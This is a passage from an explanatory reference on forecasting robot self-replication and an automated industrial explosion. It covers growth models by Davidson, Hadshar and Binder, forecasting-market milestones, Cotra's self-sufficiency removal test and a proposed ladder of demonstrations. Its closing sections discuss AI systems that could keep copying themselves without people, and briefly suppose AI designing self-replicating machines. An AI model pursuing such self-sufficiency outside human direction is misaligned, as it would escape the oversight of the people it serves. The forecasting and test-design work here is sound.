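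The price is realistic, since UBTech's full-size humanoids bring in about $95,000 each. The value of the work is much less realistic, because no humanoid on sale can do everything a manual worker does. A robot at half a worker's speed would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself. Robots also wear out. If a robot lasted only a year, $100,000 of the $240,000 it earned would go towards replacing it, and paying for an additional robot would take almost nine months. If it lasted five months, the number of robots would never grow.

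Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Robots that double in a year also need twice as many factories in a year, so a single year's work has to pay for all the new ones. Let f be the share of the price that pays for the factory, and T the doubling time in years. In thousands of dollars, the work covers the cost when

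240 × T = 100 × [(1 − f) + 10f / T]

With f at 20%, T is 1.1 years. Even if factory costs made up the whole price, T would be about two years, the upper end of the range Davidson and Hadshar reach by a rougher argument. They add that building factories quickly costs extra and that cheap AI labour might halve the cost of a robot. They again estimate about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method.

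The paper's estimates of the initial doubling time aren't entirely consistent. The main text says it might be "on the order of a year", while the appendix with the calculations concludes that it is a few years. Both estimates seem reasonable given how rough the inputs are.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up later, as robots get cheaper to make. Based on other industries, they think the stock of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The stock would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. When they extended the pattern until robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they got doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second. These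 results mainly show that the pattern must break down before that point.

### Binder's input-output method

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates the doubling time for a whole economy, including its mines and power stations. He uses input-output tables, which record purchases between industries, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying automaton, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

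The condition is that each industry makes exactly enough to cover everything the others need from it:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out buildings and machines. B gives the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital required for everything to grow at rate g. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume. The solution gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

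An invented economy with two industries, materials and machines, shows how this works:

- Making $1 of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $2 of installed machines.
- Making $1 of machines uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 of installed machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. This takes $40 of materials, and the materials industry must make $50 because it uses $10 itself. The machine makers need $100 of installed machines and the materials industry needs another $100, so the economy has $200 of machines. Of the $100 it makes each year, $20 replaces worn-out machines and $80 adds to the stock. The stock therefore grows by 80/200, or 40% a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.7 years.

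If the materials industry needed twice as much machinery, perhaps because the ore had become poorer, and the machine factories stayed the same, the economy would need $300 of machines to produce the same output. Replacements would take $30 of the $100 produced each year, so growth would fall to 70/300, or 23% a year, and the doubling time would rise to three years.

Growth also depends on the mix of products the economy makes at the start. If the economy made only $25 of materials, it could build at most $50 of machines a year, however many machine factories it had. The second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to the United States, which makes too many consumer goods and services and too little metal and machinery to grow at the maximum rate immediately. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double after full automation and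 two more to double again.

### Binder's results

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American data for 398 industries to estimate a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years, if labour is free and plants run as much as they do now. Binder then adds the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and of the computers that control them, which lowers the rate to 0.56.

A $30,000 robot that replaced $30 of labour every hour of the year would pay for itself in about six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because robots, though essential, are a small part of what it has to reproduce, and the buildings and equipment around them are slower to produce. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

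The table gives some of his tests. They all assume that plants run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at $30,000, no delays or shortages | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining needs five times the capital | 0.78 | 11 months |
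| Solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| New buildings start work a year late, equipment three months late | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| Moderately higher mining and energy costs, with moderate delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of output going to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If plants run only as much as they do today and all the adjustments in the last row apply, the doubling time is about three years. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time in Binder's series by more than half a year. That seems significant, although Binder writes in his article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be very fast by today's standards.

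If labour is free, data from other rich countries give similar doubling times, from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. Binder left out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. He also couldn't find reliable figures for China, where much of the humanoid industry is, but he expects growth there would be somewhat faster.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, but only to ones that people already use or have used. Factories without people don't need offices or driver's cabs. Building a machine to last 30 years is also wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, because almost everything in the economy will be newer by the time the machine wears out. Changes like these lower Binder's estimate of the doubling time to four to eight months.

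Some of the gain comes from old methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Binder calculates that America's maximum growth rate, with free labour, has more than halved since 1947. The rate was higher when factories had no robots, which is a good reason not to treat a high maximum rate as a sign that self-replication is near.

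### Prices and physical capacity

These estimates measure machines in dollars, which can mislead. If a shortage doubles the price of reducers, the value added by reducer factories rises. Dividing the factories' capital by their value added then makes it look as if they can copy themselves faster, although they make no more reducers than before.

Binder replies that the tables are detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That test was impressive, but it covered five years of ordinary growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery has 16 times its current share of output, and nobody has tested the tables on a change that large.

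An industry in the tables can also combine products that can't replace one another. Spending more on the machinery industry might produce plenty of bulldozers but no more of the machines that print advanced chips. In comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that making enough of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required and that more spending could make up for long delivery times. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. Another reader pointed out that factories could expand production of older types of chip much more easily, which would help if robots could run on them.

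### Delays and wear

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery but produces nothing. In the two-industry example, a one-year wait before new machines start work would cut growth from 40% to about 28% a year and lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Delays do more harm in a faster-growing economy, because more growth is lost during each delay. Binder argues that materials sit unused for only about half the construction time on average, since builders install the last of them just before a factory opens. He thinks robot crews could build large plants in three to six months. They would have to match or beat the pace of Tesla's Shanghai plant, which he says took 168 days, on every project, including power stations and chip plants. If buildings were delayed by two years and equipment by six months, the economy in his model would still double every year and a half.

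Wear has less effect in his model. He assumes machines lose value at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If they wore out in proportion to use, the growth rate with round-the-clock operation would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

His measure of capital may be a bigger problem. The tables give the value of buildings and machines after depreciation. A ten-year-old lathe may be worth half its original price and still cut nearly as much metal, but a new factory would need a new lathe at full price. If copying the capital cost 50% more than its value in the tables, the example economy would need $300 of machines instead of $200, and its doubling time would be three years, the same as in the example with poorer ore. The new machines would last longer than the old ones, so the true effect is probably smaller.

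### Scarce materials

Oil is the most serious shortage in Binder's analysis. Building four times today's capital with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil, so the economy would have to switch to other energy sources as it grew. A reader objected that Binder's solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which isn't enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and said batteries can be expensive. The 1.5 years in the table is therefore probably too short for an economy that runs on solar power. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest limit on growth with current technology.

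Metals matter less, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore containing about 0.15% copper, which would take roughly 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be bulkier. These figures come from an appendix that Binder says he wrote with heavy AI assistance and polished less than the main text.

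### The assumption of full automation

All the doubling times above depend on machines doing every necessary job. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

If people still had to do one task in 20, he expects that engineers would automate those tasks before production reached the 20-fold limit. At Binder's rate, they would have only about four years to automate what had proved hardest.

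Economists' models can give much slower growth even if AI replaces workers completely. In modelling by RAND, an American research organisation, yearly GDP growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher when AI could fully replace workers than when it only assisted them. The difference from Binder's results may be partly due to what is measured. Binder counts physical output instead of GDP, because goods that machines make in huge numbers would become very cheap and add less to GDP.

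Another reader asked who would buy so many goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. One answer in Binder's article is that countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. If they reinvested half of it, output would double every 20 months. Production tables can't be used to test how much they would choose to reinvest. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

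### Signs of a self-reinforcing loop

The clearest sign that machines had begun to multiply themselves would be a fall in human hours per robot, counted across the whole supply chain, while output rose. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 took 1,000 hours of human work, from mining to final testing, for a total of 16 million hours. If output then grew 16-fold, to 256,000 a year, and each robot still took 800 hours, the total would rise nearly 13-fold, to about 205 million hours. At 50 hours per robot, it would fall to under 13 million.

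The human hours needed to produce each robot would also fall for ordinary reasons. Companies save a great deal of labour when they move from building robots by hand to mass production. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, costs in hardware industries halve with every one to two and a half doublings of production. At the slower end of that range, 16-fold growth in production would cut costs to a third, and hours might fall about as much. AI-directed human labour could cut hours further, by up to six times if their guesses about workers and firms are right. A fall from 1,000 hours to 300 would therefore be weak evidence that machines were doing the work. Continued falls after mass production was well established, in the parts and materials industries as well as in assembly, would be much harder to explain any other way.

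Other statistics would help to tell a loop from an ordinary boom:

| Statistic | Boom that depends on people | Self-reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Total human hours in the supply chain | Rise along with output | Level off or fall while output keeps doubling |
| Where new robots go | Mostly shops, laboratories, warehouses and homes | Increasingly to mines, construction sites and plants that make parts and machinery |
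| Growth when workers are scarce | Slows | Continues |
| Machinery and metals as a share of all output | May rise for a few years | Rise many times over |

The share of output is the easiest of these to check. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and basic metals rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. But a war or a rush to build data centres would also raise these shares, so a rise is weak evidence unless human hours per unit are also falling.

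Binder expects that investors would compete for machinery and construction workers at the start of an industrial explosion, and that more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. A rise in manufacturing jobs would therefore not rule out a loop, as long as output was rising much faster than employment.

Official statistics may be too slow to show when robots begin to speed up robot production. The United States conducts the survey behind its detailed input-output tables every five years, and in August 2026 the latest tables described 2017. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between surveys, so anyone watching for this feedback loop would need monthly figures from companies on robot shipments and hours worked.

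## Demonstrations that would count as strong evidence

Forecasters have proposed several demonstrations that would be more convincing than videos of robots folding laundry. Most involve building something familiar, such as furniture, a computer or a house. A developer could pass many of these tests with a machine trained to make only one product. Ajeya Cotra has proposed a much stricter test of whether production continues after all the people are removed.

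### Furniture, computers and houses

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of questions with Epoch AI about what robots will be able to do. *Questions by exmateriae*, the page of the user who posted them, gave these estimates on 15 October 2026:

| What robots can build on their own | Estimated date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA furniture | November 2029 | 32 |
| A personal computer | February 2030 | 23 |
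| A small house | August 2032 | 16 |

In June, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and an estimate of August 2030, six months later than its October estimate. With so few forecasters, a few new forecasts can move the date by months.

The dates also depend on what counts as success. Rivière and Denain (2026) set a demanding version of the furniture task in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI. The robot must assemble a piece comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, sturdy enough for normal use, in at most four times an average person's time and without having trained on that model. Metaculus may judge its question by different rules. In February 2026 no robot was close to meeting Rivière and Denain's standard. The best one they found could position planks, but a person drove all the screws, and the last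 plank had special handles.

A robot passed a looser version of this test years ago. Fortune (2018) reported that a two-armed robot with a 3D camera and force sensors had assembled an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds, after researchers told it how the pieces fit together. A roboticist told Scientific American that a single system that could assemble everything in the IKEA catalogue was still a dream.

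On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025. The robot must be able to assemble most IKEA packages meant for one person to build, so a robot that can build only one chair would fail. But the question allows robots trained specifically for the task, so a company could pass by training its robot on the published catalogue.

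A robot that passed Rivière and Denain's version could follow unfamiliar plans, use tools and handle parts of many shapes, all useful skills for assembling machines. But IKEA designs its furniture for amateurs to assemble, and every part comes already cut and drilled to fit. Passing would be little evidence that robots can make parts or find faults.

The computer task is closer to building robots because robots are full of cables. In Rivière and Denain's version, the components are already mounted, and the robot plugs in at least three kinds of cable inside an ordinary desktop case. The computer must then start and work normally. No robot had tried the whole task by February 2026. One system had inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids could plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability.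 A developer could make the task far easier by practising on one roomy case with short, stiff cables, so the testers should choose the case.

Having robots build a house would test their endurance. Vernon estimates in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of human labour. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. At those speeds, ten robots would need between 19 days and seven months of continuous work, which is long enough for mistakes in the foundations to cause problems in the roof.

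The easiest way to pass would be to print concrete walls and leave the wiring and plumbing to people, or to deliver finished rooms from a factory. A fair test would start with ordinary building materials and end with working lights and taps. The forecast date for the house is less than three years after the date for the furniture, although building sites are much harder for robots than a prepared room. Either the forecasters expect skills to spread quickly from one kind of work to another, or they expect Metaculus to accept a very simple house.

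### Model cars, Lego and kitchens

Another Metaculus question concerns the first general AI system. According to a copy of the question's rules on Longterm Wiki, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The same system must also have general robotic capabilities, a condition that involves assembling a detailed model car from instructions.

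The model car has smaller and fiddlier parts than a dressing table, but a developer who knows the kit in advance can train a robot on it for a year. Building the car is also a weaker test than building a computer that has to start, because the car only has to look right. The question's forecast date covers more than the car, because one system must meet all the conditions.

Manifold's question on a 5,000-piece Lego set requires a previously unreleased set, so that the robot can't rely on a memorised kit. The robot must read the manual and build the whole model in one attempt without help. If it placed 99.9% of the pieces correctly and never fixed a mistake, it would finish 5,000 pieces less than 1% of the time, so passing would be good evidence that it can check its own work. Lego still makes assembly easier, because the bricks are accurately made and click into place. The rules also accept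 a video from the robot's manufacturer as evidence.

This thinly traded market's headline estimate was June 2034, though bettors gave a 57% chance to dates before 2030. The headline appears to be an average, and a 6% chance of a date between 2050 and 2100 is enough to make it years later. For an easier task, building Lego at a kindergartner's level, the Metaculus estimate in October 2025 was March 2027, based on 219 forecasters.

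Forecasters have also considered household robots. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032. A month later, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 53%. Such a robot would have to cope with unfamiliar rooms, stairs and pets, but it wouldn't have to make or repair anything. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a smaller test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Manifold's estimate for when a robot would pass was July 2030. The test would be much easier in a kitchen with a pod machine.

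Manifold's question on robot cooks, which mirrors one on Metaculus, requires the robot to work in any kitchen and take at most 130% of a professional cook's time. Industrial tests could use a similar rule.

Vague rules for resolving a question can raise its forecast. Metaculus asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. The estimated chance rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, and the page lists uncertainty about the rules as one reason to expect a yes. Some robots already sell for less than $20,000, so the outcome depends mostly on what counts as learning a new task.

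Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how AI tests that seem to require real intelligence have repeatedly turned out to be passable with a narrow method. Any test built around one product could have the same problem.

### The removal test

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone. A population of AI systems, together with its chips, factories, power plants and robots, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition does not include a list of tasks.

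The machines would need to constantly repair power lines, buildings and chips just to stay switched on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. To keep growing, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

As in Cotra's power plant example, the result would depend on what companies had installed as well as on what their machines could do. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their production within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks that disagreement about this is important.

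Nobody can run the full test, but a company could lock everyone out of one plant. The lockout would have to be long, because if each machine needed a person about once in 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, many would still be running after a few weeks, but only about 1% after six months. It would also have to outlast the plant's stocks of spare parts and supplies, and the company should measure output in the last month rather than the average. People at the suppliers would still be working, so the result would apply only to the plant's own labour.

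### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the removal test into three thresholds. Let Y be a sector's output with people and machines together, M its output with machines alone, and P its output with people alone. Her thresholds are then:

- Adequacy: M > 0. Machines can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity: M > P. Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
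- Supremacy: M > Y. Removing the people would raise output.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 gearboxes a week. Its machines alone could make 50, and its workers could make 20 by hand. The factory has passed adequacy and parity, even though losing its workers would cut output by 95%, compared with 98% for losing its machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Supremacy would require the machines to make more than 1,000 gearboxes a week without the workers.

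Cotra thinks that no major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy. Farms have far better machines than they had a thousand years ago, but without people the harvest would still be zero. She compares supremacy to chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer win.

The most important threshold for self-replication is adequacy, the point at which machines can only just produce something without people. It would be easy to miss, because a company whose machines can barely manage alone has no reason to send its staff home to test them. Machines can also pass a short trial without being adequate if they are finishing work that people set up.

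Whether a plant reaches parity depends on which machines a tester takes away. Nobody can etch a modern chip by hand, so if the tester takes away every machine, a chip plant reaches parity as soon as it reaches adequacy. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) uses a clearer comparison between firing all the people and going back to the AI of 2020. An ordinary plant in 2020 made plenty of chips, so by this standard the machines alone would have to outperform that plant with its staff.

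A Redwood Research post gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032, about two and a half years after her date for parity in AI research. The post's own estimate for a similar milestone is late 2034, though it describes its numbers as unstable. That milestone also covers winning wars and explicitly requires fully autonomous manufacturing.

Cotra expects a short gap because she thinks AI will speed up AI research first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, and the main job left would be to install them widely and build enough robots. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this might take a year or two.

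Building enough robots could by itself take longer. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Denain and Rivière consider production of up to three million humanoids a year clearly possible by the end of 2030. At that rate, building one robot for each of ten million workers would take more than three years, or just over one year if each robot did three workers' shifts. For 50 million workers, it would take five and a half years even with robots working three shifts. Parity needs fewer robots than full replacement, and specialised machines would do some of the work, so Cotra's date is possible, but it leaves little room for delay.

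### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with her, gave it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never exist.

Lee expects a weaker milestone at least a decade earlier, when an AI could run a whole society if people agreed to wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, though he doubts they would.

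They disagree less about manufacturing than these dates suggest. Lee thinks that once a prototype has all the necessary human abilities, it would take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Going from a thousand robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so even on his schedule the number would double every 7 to 14 months. That is close to the estimated growth rates for a fully automated industry. Lee also agrees that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when someone will build a good enough robot.

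Lee doubts that steel and plastic can match a body that heals. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, he says, but nobody is close to building an artificial bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. Hands might likewise need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra expects much more intelligent AI to help with such problems. It might skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case we would get no warning from tests of humanoids.

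Both named observations that would change their minds:

| Observation in the next few years | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots stop improving | Later, for the robot path | Later |
| Robot hands improve steadily | Sooner | Sooner |
| Many more humanoids, cheap and easy to repair | Sooner | Sooner, even if their hands are poor |
| Specialised machines spread, but few humanoids | Sooner | People will probably remain essential |

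Cotra and Lee disagree most clearly about the last row. Lee thinks specialised machines will leave a small share of each job to people, so he watches for robots that can take over the whole job. Cotra expects any kind of automation to reduce the number of people needed, though she accepts that the last part of the work may require humanoids or something stranger. A good demonstration for both would therefore focus on the leftover work, such as repairs in awkward places.

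As long as most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, counting them is a poor substitute for such a test. Counting only those that do paid work without supervision would be closer to what Lee has in mind.

One demonstration might not be enough for Lee and Cotra to agree. Suppose Lee gives self-sufficiency within ten years a 2% chance (a guess, since his own figure covers 20 years) and Cotra gives it 55%. A result that is 25 times as likely if self-sufficiency will arrive within ten years as if it won't would raise Lee's estimate to about 34% and Cotra's to about 97%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise Lee's to about 93%.

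### Surveys of forecasters

Survey results vary widely depending on how much physical work their definitions include. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports results from a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, but they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or to an equally profound transformation. They made these forecasts before any of the robot models that now do household tasks existed, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would say today.

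Experts can also agree to a definition without taking it literally. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven or eight of ten people expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she questioned some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition of general AI. A survey about physical work would be more useful if respondents had to predict when robots would pass a specific test, such as repairing an unfamiliar pump within a day.

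### Conditions for a credible test

The proposed milestones leave different gaps. Nine conditions would close most of them:

| Condition | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| Outsiders draw tasks at random, and the robots haven't trained on them | Practising a few flattering tasks |
| Nobody steers or coaches the robots | Presenting a person's skill as the robot's |
| Observers log every intervention and all standby time | Hiding labour in rescues, resets and waiting |
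| Observers list everything that enters the site | Buying the hardest parts |
| The test runs for months | Stopping before faults accumulate or stocks run out |
| Robots do all the repairs, including their own | Replacing worn machines with fresh ones |
| The developer reports speed and full cost | Succeeding too slowly or expensively to matter |
| Outside observers fix the rules in advance and publish every attempt | Showing only the best result |
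| The first copy makes a second copy | Making something that looks like a copy but can't reproduce |

Tests of unseen tasks also need to use objects that the robot has not trained on. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with keys. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Testers could avoid this problem by buying the locks, pumps or motors after the developer has finished training the model.

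Disconnecting the site from outside networks would prevent teleoperation, but it could also cut robots off from an AI model that runs in a data centre. If the robots depend on such a model, observers should watch the data centre and record what passes between it and the robots. They should count software updates and advice from engineers as imports, along with chips and motors. If an expert has to explain a fault over the phone, the system lacks some of the information it needs.

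A demonstration is stronger evidence if it runs long enough for parts to wear out and the robots to replace them. Figure has released an hour of unedited video of a humanoid sorting packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. This is much better evidence than a short clip, but an hour is too short to show wear. Even a six-month test can miss the failure of a bearing that lasts two years. Testers could start with machines near the end of their working lives, so that the robots have to replace the parts that fail last.

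Human speed is a useful standard for a single task, but a self-replicating system must meet the more basic requirement of copying itself before it wears out. A workshop that lasts six years and takes two years to copy itself can leave three successors. If copying took eight years, the number of workshops would shrink. Cost matters for a similar reason, since a developer could spend billions on specialists and spare machines to get one success that nobody could afford to repeat.

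The NASA team's fertility test required a copy to make another copy. To make the test stricter, observers should also measure parts from each generation instead of just checking that the machines run, because small losses of accuracy add up. If each generation of machine tools had errors 10% larger than the last, the second copy's errors would be only 21% larger than the original's, and it might seem fine. By the seventh copy, the errors would have almost doubled.

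### A ladder of six demonstrations

The ladder below is this reference's synthesis, and its pass marks are judgements, not established standards. All nine conditions apply wherever they are relevant. NASA based its phases mainly on how raw the starting materials were. This ladder adds repair and long periods of unattended operation, because much of the remaining human labour is there.

| Demonstration | Pass mark | What it would leave unproven |
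|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair 100 unfamiliar machines with faults that outsiders chose | At least 90 still work a month later; no human help; at most four times a technician's time | Making the spare parts |
| 2. Run a machine shop on unfamiliar orders for six months | Less than one human hour per 1,000 machine-hours; 99% of parts pass inspection | Making the machines |
| 3. Build ten robots from bars, sheets, wire and bought electronics | The robots make their own motors, gearboxes and bearings, and the new robots pass the repair test | Making the workshop |
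| 4. Copy the whole workshop, then have the copy make another | No measurable loss of accuracy; each copy takes less than a third of the workshop's working life; people do less than 1% of the labour | Mining, metalmaking, power and electronics |
| 5. Build a plant and its power supply on empty ground, starting from ore | A year of normal output; only electronics imported, with the labour behind them reported | Making electronics |
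| 6. Make a working successor to the whole system from raw materials, including chips | No imported parts or human labour; the successor runs for two years and completes its own successor | Continuing after accessible materials run out |

The sixth demonstration would probably involve many mines and factories. It is the only one that meets the full definition of self-replication. But a system that passed the fifth could already multiply quickly as long as people supplied it with chips.

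A useful robot could reach the pass marks while still being imperfect. If robots repaired 90 machines out of 100, their true success rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, so they would still leave many faults for people to fix. In the second demonstration, a shop with 50 machines running around the clock could use about eight hours of human time a week, roughly one visit from a technician.

Developers may pass these tests out of order. A company with excellent specialised machines might make its own motors and gearboxes long before any robot could repair an unfamiliar pump. Lee would expect that, and would also expect people to keep doing the repairs. If robots passed the repair test first, the remaining work would look more like building enough machines, as Cotra expects.

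The repair test is also the cheapest. It needs a hundred ordinary machines, a few technicians to plant the faults and set the comparison times, and a month's wait to see whether the repairs last. A standards institute could run it every year with new machines and publish the share the robots repaired, even while they were still failing to repair most of the machines.
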